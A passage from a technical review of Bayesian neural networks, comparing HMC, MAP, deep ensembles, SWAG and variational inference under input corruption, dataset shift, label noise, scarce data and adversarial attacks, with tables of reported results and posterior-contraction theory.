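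$$\sum_i c_i x_i = c_0.$$

Two neighbouring pixels that always have the same value are one example, with $x_1 - x_2 = 0$. For each first-layer unit $j$ with weights $w_{ij}$ and offset $b_j$, the combination

$$\sum_i c_i w_{ij} - c_0 b_j$$

does not affect any training prediction. If the weights and offsets have independent Gaussian priors of equal variance, this combination keeps its prior distribution in the posterior, while the MAP solution sets it to zero. In the example, the training data constrain the sum of the two pixels' weights but not their difference. Noise that brightens one pixel and not the other brings this difference into play.

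To check this on MNIST, Izmailov and colleagues ranked directions in the input space by how much the training digits vary along them. In the directions with the least variation, the first-layer weights of the HMC samples almost exactly followed the prior, while those of the MAP solution were close to zero. Noise along the 50 least-varying directions hurt HMC but barely affected the MAP network, while noise along the 50 most-varying directions hurt both about equally.

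In a convolutional network, each first-layer filter is applied to small patches, so the relations that matter are those among pixels within a patch. Moving a digit sideways barely changes its patches, which explains why HMC handled such shifts well. Gaussian noise breaks all of these relations. An exact relation is unlikely to hold across all the patches of 60,000 digits, but an approximate one appears to be enough. The filter weights sampled by HMC also followed the prior in the directions where the patches vary least.

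The same thing can happen deeper in the network. If a hidden unit outputs zero for all the training images, the training data don't determine the weights leading out of it, and a corrupted image may switch the unit on.

### Why less exact methods can do better

A deep ensemble averages several approximate MAP solutions. With a weight penalty, each member has almost no weight in the undetermined directions, so the average also has almost none. Even without a penalty, ordinary training on MNIST stayed competitive, because the weights start small and those in unused directions stay small. Larger starting weights reduced accuracy on most corruptions.

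Two other methods also have this protection. SWAG builds its distribution from weights collected late in ordinary training, after weight decay has shrunk the unused ones. Monte Carlo dropout switches off units in a network that is close to a MAP solution.

Variational inference's behavior under corruption depends on the covariance of the fitted Gaussian. With an unrestricted covariance, it would reproduce the prior in the directions the data don't determine and fail as HMC does. The usual version fits an independent Gaussian to each weight. This underestimates the spread in directions such as the difference between two pixels' weights, which helps under corruption, but it still reproduces the prior for the weights of a pixel that is always zero. In the MNIST table, the usual version beat HMC by 19 points under Gaussian noise but was 8 points behind the MAP solution.

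This advantage does not carry over to a larger network. Seligmann, Becker and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Deep Ensembles*, trained 20-layer networks by many methods on CIFAR-10 and compared them with the HMC draws from the earlier study. They measured both accuracy and calibration. A model is well calibrated if, for instance, 80% of the predictions it makes with 80% confidence are correct. The expected calibration error sorts predictions into $K$ groups by confidence and averages the gap between accuracy and confidence:

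$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \frac{n_k}{N}\,\big|\text{accuracy}_k - \text{confidence}_k\big|,$$

where $n_k$ of the $N$ predictions fall in group $k$. The table compares clean images with the strongest level of corruption.

| Method | Accuracy, clean | Accuracy, corrupted | Calibration error, clean | Calibration error, corrupted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HMC | 90.3% | 59.2% | 6.9% | 5.5% |
| MAP | 92.5% | 68.9% | 4.5% | 21.7% |
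| Deep ensemble | 94.4% | 73.3% | 1.0% | 7.5% |
| Variational inference | 89.8% | 58.4% | 4.6% | 26.8% |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 92.7% | 62.9% | 0.8% | 14.1% |
| SWAG | 92.1% | 69.6% | 4.2% | 1.8% |

Variational inference and HMC both lost 31 points of accuracy, and variational inference also became badly overconfident. HMC's average confidence fell by only about 19 points, so it went from underconfident on clean images to about 5 points overconfident on corrupted ones, compared with 22 points for the MAP solution. People hope Bayesian averaging will reduce overconfidence in this way, but SWAG was better calibrated than HMC and ten points more accurate.

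The networks in this comparison evidently had a better training recipe than those in the original HMC study. The MAP network here reached 92.5% accuracy on clean images, whereas the standard network in the original study reached 83.4%. Seligmann and colleagues also note a published criticism that the separate HMC chains differ too much from one another to represent the true posterior.

Of the methods compared, an ensemble of variational networks trained with second-order updates matched HMC's predictions most closely under strong corruption. Its accuracy was 65.7%, while the deep ensemble, which matched HMC less well, reached 73.3%. A closer approximation to HMC therefore does not guarantee higher accuracy on corrupted inputs.

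### Priors that fit the data

If the prior causes the errors in undetermined directions, a natural remedy is a prior that is narrow in those directions. Izmailov and colleagues tried changing the prior's general shape, using Laplace, Student-t and other priors, but none matched the MAP solution on all corruptions. They also tried a "cold" posterior, which raises the posterior density to a high power to concentrate it around its peaks. This improved results on noise but worsened them on brightness and stripes.

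Their main proposal, called EmpCov, takes its shape from the training inputs. With inputs shifted to have mean zero, the covariance matrix is

$$\Sigma = \frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{i=1}^{n} x_i x_i^\top,$$

and the weights into each first-layer unit get the prior

$$w \sim \mathcal{N}(0,\; \alpha\Sigma + \epsilon I),$$

where $\alpha$ sets the overall scale and $\epsilon$ is a small positive constant. If the data do not vary at all in some direction, $\Sigma$ contributes nothing there and the prior variance is only $\epsilon$. In the ReLU example, $\epsilon = 0.0001$ would reduce the standard deviation of the noise from 3 to 0.03. For a convolutional network, the covariance of the image patches takes the place of $\Sigma$. The prior uses the training inputs but not their labels.

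With EmpCov, the fully connected network on MNIST and the convolutional network on CIFAR-10 performed about as well as deep ensembles. The gains were largest for noise and for images from another source. But HMC still did worse than the MAP solution on CIFAR-10 images with reduced contrast. For the convolutional network on MNIST, accuracy rose from 32.7% to 58.3% under Gaussian noise but hardly improved for brightness and fog.

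These last two corruptions make the whole image lighter. If every pixel rises by $c$, the output of a filter with weights $w_{ab}$ changes by

$$c \sum_{a,b} w_{ab}$$

away from the edges of the image. A large negative shift can push a ReLU unit below zero everywhere and erase its output. Izmailov and colleagues therefore added a Laplace prior that pulls the sum of each filter's weights towards zero. With this prior, called SumFilter, HMC matched or beat the MAP solution on all the MNIST corruptions except impulse noise and edges only. It did not help against Gaussian noise, so neither of the two priors fixes the whole problem.

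A prior that follows the variance of the inputs can also favour the wrong features. In the spurious-correlation test, the ten added pixels varied a lot, so EmpCov allowed large weights on them. The fully connected network's accuracy fell from 90.8% to 87.0%. Izmailov and colleagues give the example of digits written on patterned wallpaper, where most of the variation could come from the wallpaper.

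Wang and Aitchison (2022), in *Robustness to corruption in pre-trained Bayesian neural networks*, adjusted the test images rather than the prior. Their method, ShiftMatch, matches the correlations between neighbouring positions in these images to those in the training data. It works with existing HMC samples because it does not alter the likelihood during training. On CIFAR-10-C, the corrupted version of CIFAR-10, it outperformed both EmpCov and plain deep ensembles.

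ShiftMatch uses a whole batch of corrupted test images to estimate the correlations, an advantage the ensembles did not have. This can help even without Bayesian inference. Seligmann and colleagues found that, on tissue images from a different source, computing a network's normalisation statistics from the test batch was enough to remove the entire loss of accuracy. A fair comparison would give the ensembles the same batch.

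### Shifts in real data

In *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019) made the first large comparison of uncertainty methods under shift. According to Seligmann and colleagues, deep ensembles did best in it and variational inference did worst. *Explicit Abstention Knobs for Predictable Reliability in Video Question Answering* (2026) summarises another of its findings, that recalibrating a trained model on familiar data is not enough once the data shift. So it was already reasonable to prefer ensembles before anyone had run HMC on such a task.

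Seligmann and colleagues moved from artificial corruption to WILDS, a collection of datasets with shifts that occur in practice. Most of their tests started from a pretrained network and fine-tuned it, with variational inference applied only to the last layers. The table gives scores on shifted data for five tasks:

- animal species in photographs from new camera traps (F1 score averaged over species, which gives rare animals equal weight)
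- land use in satellite images from later years (accuracy in the worst region)
- genetic treatments of cells, from new laboratory batches (accuracy over 1,139 classes)
- toxic online comments (accuracy for the worst demographic group)
- star ratings from new reviewers (accuracy for the reviewer at the tenth percentile).

| Task | MAP | Deep ensemble | SWAG ensemble | Variational inference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
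| Animals | 28.0 | 31.2 | 33.7 | 28.2 |
| Land use | 31.0 | 34.2 | 33.8 | 30.6 |
| Cells | 8.3 | 12.2 | 12.6 | 3.8 |
| Toxic comments | 42.0 | 41.9 | 42.9 | 53.7 |
| Star ratings | 45.3 | 45.3 | 44.3 | 52.7 |

On the three image tasks, ensembling helped, while variational inference either didn't help or made results worse. The ensembles were also much better calibrated. On the animal task, the calibration error fell from 14.0% for the MAP solution to 1.9% for the deep ensemble. Replacing the ensemble's standard networks with SWAG networks improved results only slightly on average.

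The text tasks gave the opposite result and are the best evidence for variational inference under shift. In the toxic comment task, variational inference gained 11.7 points on the worst group. Seligmann and colleagues suspected that the MAP solution's weight penalty was too strong, but reducing it closed only part of the gap. Ensembles probably failed on the text tasks because all the members started from the same pretrained language model and ended up in the same mode.

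Still, variational inference improved star-rating predictions with or without a shift in reviewers. It led by 8.3 points on reviewers who also appeared in the training data, slightly more than its 7.4-point lead on new reviewers, so it was a better way to train this model in general. But it was also more overconfident, with a calibration error of 15.4% on new reviewers compared with 6.7% for the MAP solution.

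### Fine-tuning large models

*Bayesian Adaptation Gym* compares several ways of placing a posterior on the low-rank adapter of a large pretrained model. In one test, Qwen3-8B, a language model with 8 billion weights, was fine-tuned on primary-school science questions and then given harder exam questions.

The comparison includes temperature scaling, a simple non-Bayesian correction that divides a trained network's scores by a single number chosen on held-out data. This makes the network less confident without changing its answers. The Laplace approximation in the table uses the curvature of the loss to fit a Gaussian around a trained adapter. The figures for harder questions are averages over biology, computer science, chemistry, mathematics and physics.

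| Method | Accuracy, harder questions | Calibration error, familiar questions | Calibration error, harder questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard adapter | 67.6% | 5.6% | 21.8% |
| Standard adapter with temperature scaling | 67.6% | 3.3% | 12.6% |
| Ensemble of ten adapters | 68.2% | 5.7% | 19.2% |
| Laplace approximation | 66.9% | 7.1% | 11.4% |
| Variational inference | 68.3% | 3.3% | 14.9% |
| Variational inference in a smaller subspace | 68.6% | 2.6% | 14.1% |

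Accuracy hardly depended on the method. Variational inference cut the calibration error by about a third, but temperature scaling cut it more and needs one pass per answer instead of ten. *Bayesian Adaptation Gym* describes this kind of test as weak because the answers depend mostly on what the model learned before fine-tuning.

In one test, a model answers yes-or-no questions about medical scans with increasing amounts of noise. Accuracy fell sharply for every method. On the noisiest scans, the standard adapter remained confident in its wrong answers, while the variational and Laplace versions were much less certain. Temperature scaling was also competitive.

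In another test, models were trained to work out the output of logic circuits from drawings, then tested on the same kind of problem written as a formula. For the smallest model, with 0.6 billion weights, the standard adapter and variational inference both scored about 83% on formulas. With 1.7 billion weights, the standard adapter scored 78% and variational inference 66%, although they had been within about a point of each other on drawings. Results for this model varied considerably between random starts, so the size of the gap is uncertain, but we clearly should not assume that a posterior over the adapter makes a model more accurate under shift.

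Lin, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian-LoRA*, report larger gains in calibration. Their method reduced calibration error by up to 84% in models with 7 to 30 billion weights, and training took about 1.2 times the resources needed for a standard adapter. Accuracy on both familiar and shifted data was competitive with the standard adapter, so here too the benefit was in calibration.

Neither ensembles nor temperature scaling is reliable under every shift. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) tested large pretrained models for satellite images and found that both methods left large calibration errors when clouds covered the scene. Clouds also changed which models had the most useful confidence scores. On clear images, more accurate models were usually also better at giving low confidence to their errors, with a rank correlation of about 0.73. Under cloud or sensor noise the correlation fell as low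 as −0.53, so the most accurate model could be one of the worst at giving low confidence to its errors.

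## Do Bayesian networks cope better with scarce, mislabelled or unbalanced data?

Bayesian networks can predict well from small datasets, especially with priors that favour few active weights. The evidence on wrong labels is more mixed, and almost nobody has compared Bayesian and standard networks on rare classes. Most of these results concern accuracy, and a few concern calibration. The survey by Xiong and colleagues is about attacks, but no published experiment seems to have varied sample size, label noise or class balance and then measured whether Bayesian networks resist attacks better than standard ones.

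### Few examples and many inputs

When data are scarce, many weight settings fit them equally well. Ordinary training picks one of these settings, while a posterior average uses them all. A deep ensemble gets part of the benefit of this averaging. The prior also matters more because there are fewer data to override it.

A linear model shows how a prior can make the posterior ignore irrelevant inputs. Suppose the inputs are uncorrelated with variance 1, the noise has variance $\sigma^2$, and a weight has a Gaussian prior of variance $v$. After $n$ examples, the posterior mean of the weight is

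$$\frac{nv}{nv + \sigma^2} \times \text{the least-squares estimate}.$$

With $n = 100$ and $\sigma^2 = 1$, a prior variance $v$ of 1 keeps 99% of the estimate, and a $v$ of 0.0001 keeps 1%. The usual Gaussian prior gives every weight the same $v$, so it cannot suppress the irrelevant inputs without also suppressing the relevant ones. A horseshoe prior draws a separate $v$ for each weight from a distribution that favours tiny values but allows very large ones, so the data determine which weights stay large.

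The Dirichlet scale mixture priors of Arnstad and colleagues give all the weights into a hidden unit one shared budget of variance, and divide it among them in random shares that add up to 1. If one input gets a large share, less remains for the others.

### What the theory of sparse priors promises

Polson and Ročková (2018), in *Posterior Concentration for Sparse Deep Learning*, proved how quickly the posterior of a sparse network concentrates around the true function. Their spike-and-slab prior sets most weights to exactly zero and draws the rest uniformly from between −1 and 1. This prior resembles dropout, but dropout weights all patterns of missing units equally, whereas the posterior weights each by how well it explains the data.

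Let $d$ be the number of inputs, $n$ the number of examples and $\alpha$ the smoothness of the true function, where $\alpha = 1$ roughly means that its slope is bounded. The rate is

$$r_n = n^{-\alpha/(2\alpha + d)}\,(\log n)^{\delta}, \qquad \delta > 1.$$

As the data accumulate, the posterior puts nearly all its probability on networks whose typical error is at most slightly larger than $r_n$. Apart from the logarithm, no method can do better for all functions of that smoothness. The theorem assumes a numerical target with Gaussian noise, a bounded function with $\alpha < d$, and a number of inputs that stays fixed as $n$ grows. It bounds the error at the training inputs.

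This rate is slow when there are many inputs. For $\alpha = 1$, and ignoring the logarithm, halving the error takes $2^{d+2}$ times as many examples. That is 16 times for two inputs, 4,096 times for ten, and about $4 \times 10^{236}$ times for a 784-pixel image of a digit. The constants are also large. For ten inputs, the proof's bound on the number of active weights contains a factor of about ten billion.

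Later theorems replace $d$ with a smaller number if the function has a simple structure. Lee, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Posterior Contraction for Sparse Neural Networks in Besov Spaces with Intrinsic Dimensionality*, let the smoothness $s_j$ differ between inputs and obtained the rate

$$n^{-\tilde s/(2\tilde s + 1)}\,(\log n)^{3/2}, \qquad \frac{1}{\tilde s} = \sum_{j=1}^{d} \frac{1}{s_j}.$$

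A function that ignores input $j$ is perfectly smooth in that direction, so $s_j$ can be arbitrarily large and the input adds almost nothing to the sum. If only two of ten inputs matter and both have smoothness 1, halving the error takes about 16 times as many examples instead of 4,096. "Intrinsic dimension" here describes how the target depends on the inputs, not the dimension of the data manifold.

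The improvement comes from adapting the architecture to the unknown function, not from averaging over a posterior. Lee and colleagues note that a non-Bayesian network trained by least squares reaches the same rate if someone chooses its architecture to suit that function. The Bayesian version adapts automatically because it puts a prior on the network's width and sparsity. In practice, people choose the size of a standard network by testing several on held-out data, which may achieve much the same result.

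The priors in the theorems also differ from those used in practice. Spike-and-slab priors are hard to sample from because of their exact zeros. Lee and colleagues also cover some continuous priors, but these must put nearly all their probability extremely close to zero, which the horseshoe does not. *Posterior and variational inference for deep neural networks with heavy-tailed weights* (Castillo and Egels, 2024) showed that suitably scaled heavy-tailed priors adapt to smoothness and intrinsic dimension together, even under a form of variational inference. The paper used a fractional posterior, which raises the likelihood to a power below 1 and so gives the data less influence.

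In most of these results the prior changes with the number of examples. Nguyen, Westerhout and Arbel (2026), in *Sieve-free ReLU Bayesian priors with near-minimax posterior contraction*, found fixed priors that still give a near-optimal rate, again with a fractional posterior. Their networks have only one hidden layer, and the rate's exponent once more depends on the full number of inputs.

These rates bound the average error over typical inputs. They don't limit what an attacker can do, because adversarial examples can be a tiny fraction of all inputs.

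### Tests on small datasets

Arnstad and colleagues tested their priors on an artificial problem with ten inputs, of which only five affect the target:

$$y = 10\sin(\pi x_1 x_2) + 20\,(x_3 - \tfrac12)^2 + 10x_4 + 5x_5 + \text{noise}.$$

They also predicted the number of rings in the shells of abalone, a sea snail, from eight measurements. All the networks had 16 hidden units, and HMC drew the samples. The table gives the root-mean-square error of the averaged prediction.

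| Prior | Artificial, 100 examples | Artificial, 200 | Artificial, 500 | Abalone, 10% of the data | Abalone, all data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | 2.60 | 1.44 | 1.15 | 2.92 | 1.99 |
| Horseshoe | 2.08 | 1.26 | 1.11 | 2.58 | 1.95 |
| Dirichlet, horseshoe scales | 2.36 | 1.24 | 1.11 | 2.48 | 1.97 |
| Dirichlet, Student's t scales | 1.89 | 1.25 | 1.11 | 2.70 | 1.96 |

The best sparse prior reduced the error by 27% compared with the Gaussian when there were 100 examples, but by only 4% when there were 500. No sparse prior was best throughout, but all three beat the Gaussian in every column. The posterior also relied on few weights. On the abalone data, Arnstad and colleagues could remove about 90% of the weights from each draw under the Dirichlet horseshoe prior before the error rose noticeably, compared with 40% to 50% under the Gaussian and ordinary horseshoe priors.

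On their breast tumour data, the priors ranked differently on accuracy, calibration and resistance to attack. The three sparse priors each classified 96.5% of the test patients correctly and the Gaussian prior 93.9%, a difference of three patients. But the Gaussian prior had the lowest calibration error, at 2.7% compared with 2.9% to 3.2% for the others. The sparse priors, though equally accurate, differed in how well their draws resisted FGSM.

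All these experiments compare one prior with another. They are good evidence against the Gaussian prior when data are scarce, but they don't show that a Bayesian network beats a standard network trained with a penalty that favours few active weights.

*Bayesian Topological Convolutional Neural Nets* (2025) compares Bayesian and standard networks directly. In a test where the amount of blur in an image depended on its class, the Bayesian networks were more accurate when the training set was reduced. In another test, they were better calibrated for the first 20 epochs, but the standard networks eventually caught up, so an advantage in calibration may depend on when training stops. The strongest direct result for sampling is still from *On the Interplay of Priors and Overparametrization*, where a single sampled member beat a very large ensemble on a small dataset.

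Scarce data can also harm a Bayesian network, because fewer examples leave more directions in weight space undetermined. Kapoor, Maddox and colleagues (2022) point out in *On Uncertainty, Tempering, and Data Augmentation in Bayesian Classification* that extremely small datasets therefore cause the same problem that made HMC fail on corrupted images.

### How the likelihood expresses doubt about labels

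In classification, the likelihood of a weight setting is the product of the probabilities it gives to the training labels. Suppose there are two classes, and a confident weight setting gives its predicted class a probability of 0.99, while a less confident one predicts the same classes with a probability of 0.6. Each label that matches the prediction multiplies the odds in favour of the confident setting by 1.65, and each label that doesn't divides those odds by 40. If more than about 12% of the labels are wrong, the less confident setting has the higher likelihood.

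Ordinary training uses the same likelihood and faces the same trade-off, but a large network can also memorise the wrong labels one by one and remain confident about all of them. Bayesian networks may avoid this if weight settings that memorise many exceptions make up only a small part of the prior, because those settings then contribute little to the average. Whether they do make up only a small part depends on the architecture and the prior.

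The likelihood has no setting for how many labels one expects to be wrong. Kapoor and colleagues calculated what it assumes by default. If all combinations of probabilities for $C$ classes are equally plausible beforehand, then after seeing one label the expected probability of that class is

$$\frac{2}{C + 1},$$

which is 18% for ten classes and only 2% for a hundred. A real prior over weights does not make all combinations equally plausible, so these figures are only a guide. They do suggest that the usual model can treat a training label as weak evidence even if people have checked it carefully.

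### Why people sharpen the posterior

Florian Wenzel and colleagues reported in 2020 that Bayesian networks for image classification often work better with a cold posterior, which is proportional to $p(w \mid D)^{1/T}$ with a temperature $T$ below 1. With the true posterior ($T = 1$), they could do worse than standard networks. This is unexpected, because in theory the true posterior should give the best predictions on average if the prior and likelihood are right.

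One explanation is that the model assumes the wrong amount of label noise. Adlam, Snoek and Smith (2020), in *Cold Posteriors and Aleatoric Uncertainty*, argue that common priors greatly overestimate the noise in datasets such as MNIST and CIFAR, whose labels are nearly all correct. Lowering the temperature $T$ is roughly equivalent to counting each label $1/T$ times. Kapoor and colleagues calculate that, with a hundred classes, a likelihood temperature of 0.01 raises the expected probability of the given label from 2% to 50.5%.

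Aitchison (2020), in *A statistical theory of cold posteriors in deep neural networks*, traced the mismatch to the way people build these datasets. Suppose $S$ people label each image, and it enters the dataset only if they all agree. The probability of the recorded label is then

$$p(y \mid x, w)^S,$$

which amounts to a temperature of $1/S$. If one weight setting gives the label a probability of 0.9 and another 0.6, a single label favours the first by a factor of 1.5, but agreement among ten people favours it by a factor of 58.

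He tested this in three ways:

- He trained on CIFAR-10 images with about 50 human labels each instead of one. The benefit of cooling almost disappeared, although, as he notes, 50 labels strengthen the likelihood in much the same way as a lower temperature.
- He compared galaxy images on which volunteers had agreed with a random selection. Cooling cut the test error by a factor of about three on the first set, but changed it by only about 20% on the second.
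- He added wrong labels to CIFAR-10. The benefit of cooling shrank and eventually reversed.

The last result means that the untempered posterior suits noisy labels better than clean ones, so tests on carefully checked images may understate how well Bayesian networks would do on messier data. But Aitchison compared different temperatures and did not compare Bayesian networks with standard ones. He also found that cooling strongly benefited a MAP solution, so the mismatch is not specific to posterior averaging.

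Kapoor and colleagues attribute more of the effect to data augmentation, in which each training image appears in several altered versions, such as mirror images. With the usual procedure, each of $K$ versions contributes its likelihood to the power $1/K$, which weakens the evidence. In the HMC study by Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues, the effect vanished when they removed augmentation. However, *Quantifying Uncertainty in Deep Learning Approaches to Radio Galaxy Classification* (2022) found that cooling helped slightly less with augmentation. *Can a Confident Prior Replace a Cold Posterior?* (2024) concludes from earlier research that the effect has several causes, which all seem to involve either underfitting or overestimating label noise.

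These two causes overlap. *On Cold Posteriors of Probabilistic Neural Networks* (2024) gives the example of a model that can only produce probabilities between 0.2 and 0.8, fitted to data whose true class probabilities are 0.01 or 0.99. The model assumes too much noise, so it must underfit.

If the amount of label noise is known, the model can take it into account. Kapoor and colleagues added different amounts of label noise to CIFAR-10 and Tiny ImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes. Choosing the temperature to suit the noise improved accuracy over the usual likelihood at every noise level. Keeping the usual likelihood and adding a prior that favours confident predictions on the training images also improved accuracy at every level. The best setting changed with the noise level, so a temperature tuned on clean data may be wrong for noisy data. Kapoor and colleagues did not include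 a standard network in this comparison either.

### Bayesian and standard networks with wrong labels

Goel and Chen (2021), in *On the Robustness of Monte Carlo Dropout Trained with Noisy Labels*, compared networks using Monte Carlo dropout with networks of the same architecture without dropout. They gave 35% of the training images in MNIST and CIFAR-10 a random wrong label, and also used Animal-10N, a set of animal photographs with real labelling mistakes. On all three datasets, the networks with Monte Carlo dropout were more accurate on held-out images. The networks without dropout fitted the noisy training labels as well or better, which suggests that they had memorised more of the mistakes.

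Goel and Chen attribute the difference to sparsity. On MNIST, 51% of the units in one layer of the dropout network hardly responded to any image, compared with 9% in the standard network. This explanation does not require a posterior. Their standard network was trained without dropout, so the comparison does not separate the effect of training with dropout from that of averaging predictions afterwards. A network that used dropout only in training would have been the right control. In an earlier study by Chen and others, which Goel and Chen summarise, dropout also did better on noisy labels than a variational network, although the variational network is closer to strict Bayesian inference.

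How much wrong labels reduce accuracy depends on their pattern. If 35% of the labels are wrong and spread evenly over nine classes, the correct label, at 65%, is still far more common than any wrong one, at about 4%. *Uncertainty-Aware Deep Learning for Genomics Applications* (2026) instead concentrated the errors by swapping labels between two of six classes of simulated DNA sequences, and compared dropout, a Bayesian network and an ensemble. With 15% or 30% of the labels swapped, accuracy on clean test data stayed between 87% and 95%. With 50% swapped, nothing in the data distinguishes the two classes, so no method of inference can tell them apart, and accuracy averaged 76% to 79%.

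Mislabelled training data can also harm calibration. A network that has correctly learned that 35% of the labels are wrong will be about 65% confident in its answers. If it is right 95% of the time on correctly labelled images, it is badly underconfident, even though its confidence matches the training data.

A Bayesian network's uncertainty estimate is not a reliable measure of label noise. *Measuring Orthogonality as the Blind-Spot of Uncertainty Disentanglement* (2024) shuffled increasing shares of the labels in several datasets. The results were almost the same for Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10, but the estimated uncertainty differed considerably between kinds of Bayesian network. One method's estimate is therefore weak evidence of how much noise there is, unless someone has tested that method on data with known errors.

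### Rare classes

A posterior might help with a rare class because having few examples leaves many weight settings plausible. Networks sampled from the posterior should then give different predictions for inputs that resemble the rare class, making the averaged prediction less confident. This may improve calibration, but it doesn't ensure that the network recognises the rare class. The likelihood counts every example equally, so the predictions reflect how common each class was in training.

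This is correct if the classes are equally common in use. If not, one can adjust the predictions. Let $\pi_y$ be the share of class $y$ in training and $\pi'_y$ its share in use. If each class still looks the same, then

$$p'(y \mid x) \propto p(y \mid x)\,\frac{\pi'_y}{\pi_y}.$$

Suppose 1% of the training patients had a disease and the network gives a new patient a probability of 20%. Adjusting for a clinic where half the patients have the disease raises that probability to 96%. The same correction works for a standard network, so it does not require a posterior over the weights.

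No study seems to have compared Bayesian and standard networks on rare classes while changing only the class balance. The closest evidence comes from Seligmann and colleagues, who tested networks on photographs from new camera traps, using a score that gives rare animals the same weight as common ones. This test mixes the effect of rarity with that of a change of location. Variational inference scored about the same as the MAP solution and lower than the deep ensemble, so there is no sign that the variational posterior helped.

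The genomics study also includes a test with unbalanced classes, on single-cell measurements. For Monte Carlo dropout, the standard deviation of the draws and the epistemic uncertainty, which both measure disagreement between draws, ranked the cells similarly, with a rank correlation of 0.85. The correlation between the standard deviation and total uncertainty was only 0.40, compared with 0.84 in the label-noise test. So with unbalanced classes, the choice of measure can strongly affect which cells a system flags for checking.

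Xiong and colleagues observe that most research on data properties examines one property at a time, but wrong labels and rare classes can make each other worse. Suppose 100 of 10,000 examples belong to a rare class, and 2% of the other 9,900 are mislabelled as rare. Two-thirds of the 298 rare labels are then wrong. A common remedy for imbalance is to give rare examples more weight, here about 33 times as much. For an ordinary member of the common class, this raises the probability of the rare label from 2% to about 40%. In a Bayesian network, counting an example 33 times amounts to using a cold likelihood for that class alone, which is safe only if the labels are reliable.

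## Can robustness be trained into a Bayesian network, or proved of it?

Networks usually resist attacks better if their training includes attacked inputs. A computer can sometimes also prove that no attack within a given radius will succeed. Researchers developed both methods for standard networks and later adapted them to Bayesian ones. Training on attacked inputs helps Bayesian networks a great deal, but there is no clear evidence that it helps them more than it helps standard ones. The proofs cover only small networks, and mostly radii well below those used in attacks.

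### Training on attacked inputs

Adversarial training, in the form that Madry and colleagues proposed in 2017, looks for weights that do well on the worst input within the attack radius:

$$\min_w \sum_i \max_{\lVert \eta_i \rVert_\infty \le \epsilon} \mathcal{L}\big(f_w(x_i + \eta_i),\, y_i\big).$$

At each step, PGD searches for the most harmful change to each image in the batch, and an ordinary training step then fits the weights to the altered images. PGD must repeat the search each time because the updated weights have different weaknesses.

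In a Bayesian network the loss comes from the likelihood, so the natural change is to evaluate the likelihood at attacked inputs. Liu, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Adv-BNN*, did this for variational inference. Their method looks for the distribution $q$ over the weights that maximises

$$\sum_i \min_{\lVert \eta_i \rVert_\infty \le \epsilon} \mathbb{E}_{w \sim q}\big[\log p(y_i \mid x_i + \eta_i, w)\big] \;-\; \mathrm{KL}\big(q \,\Vert\, p(w)\big).$$

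Without the minimum over $\eta_i$, this is ordinary variational inference. The first term rewards fit, and the second, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, penalises distance from the prior. Each image gets a single change $\eta_i$, chosen against the whole distribution of networks. To find it, Liu and colleagues drew new network weights at every PGD step. They also allowed for scaling down the divergence term, which can otherwise be too strong for small datasets or large models.

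They compared the method with ordinary adversarial training on CIFAR-10, on STL-10 (5,000 training photographs, each 96 by 96 pixels) and on a subset of ImageNet. The radii were 0.035 and 0.07 for the first two datasets and 0.01 and 0.02 for the third.

| Data | Training | Clean | Smaller radius | Larger radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Standard network | 80.3% | 31.1% | 10.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | Adv-BNN | 79.7% | 45.4% | 18.6% |
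| STL-10 | Standard network | 63.2% | 27.4% | 7.0% |
| STL-10 | Adv-BNN | 59.9% | 37.6% | 21.1% |
| ImageNet subset | Standard network | 48.7% | 23.0% | 7.5% |
| ImageNet subset | Adv-BNN | 47.3% | 39.3% | 24.6% |

A Bayesian network without adversarial training was not robust in these tests, so Liu and colleagues attributed the gain to combining the two. They also raised the number of PGD steps to 1,000, which barely lowered accuracy, and concluded that running the attack for longer would achieve little more.

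### The lead disappears under a stronger attack

The attack computed each step from a single draw of the weights, whose gradient can be unrepresentative, so adding steps may not help much. Zimmermann (2019), in *Comment on "Adv-BNN"*, instead averaged the gradients of several draws at each step. He also retuned the adversarial training of the standard network, which made it more robust than the published baseline. Problems in the published code limited his re-test to STL-10.

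| Network | Clean | Radius 0.035, one draw | Radius 0.035, averaged | Radius 0.07, one draw | Radius 0.07, averaged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, retuned | 53.9% | 30.6% | – | 10.8% | – |
| Adv-BNN | 59.9% | 37.6% | 30.3% | 21.1% | 8.6% |
| Adv-BNN, trained on the averaged attack | 53.2% | 38.2% | 31.2% | 31.2% | 13.4% |

(A standard network has only one set of weights, so there is nothing to average.)

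Under the averaged attack, Adv-BNN was as robust as the standard network at the smaller radius and slightly less robust at the larger one. When trained on the averaged attack, it was 0.6 and 2.6 points better at the two radii, but Zimmermann thinks this may be due to the choice of settings. The original Adv-BNN had six points more clean accuracy than the retuned standard network. But the standard network that Liu and colleagues trained had even higher clean accuracy and lower robustness, so this trade-off can also occur in standard networks.

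Even the averaged attack may have been too weak, because it averages the loss gradients of the individual draws. Feng and colleagues later found this fault, among others, in other code. An attack on the loss of the averaged prediction might lower the Bayesian scores further, but could not change the standard network's scores.

Doan, Abbasnejad and colleagues (2022) proposed another defence in *Bayesian learning with information gain provably bounds risk for a robust adversarial defense*. The risk in the title is the average loss over the data distribution, so a bound on it does not rule out an adversarial example for any particular input.

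### Treating the attacker as random

Using the worst case as a likelihood does not give a posterior in the strict sense, because the worst-case values for the labels can add up to less than 1 and so are not probabilities of those labels. Suppose the probability of class A varies between 0.6 and 0.8 within the attack radius, and B is the only other class. The worst-case likelihood is then 0.6 for the label A and 0.2 for the label B, which add up to 0.8.

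*A unified Bayesian framework for adversarial robustness* replaces the worst case with a random attacker, who turns a clean input $x$ into $x'$ with probability $p(x' \mid x, w)$. The likelihood becomes an average over attacks:

$$p(y \mid x, w) = \int p(y \mid x', w)\; p(x' \mid x, w)\, dx'.$$

If the attacker always makes the same change and the posterior shrinks to a single weight setting, this reduces to adversarial training. The average is a proper likelihood as long as the attack doesn't depend on the true label. The same paper proves that an earlier scheme, proposed by Ye and Zhu in 2018, samples from two conditional distributions that cannot belong to the same joint distribution, so its draws don't come from a valid posterior.

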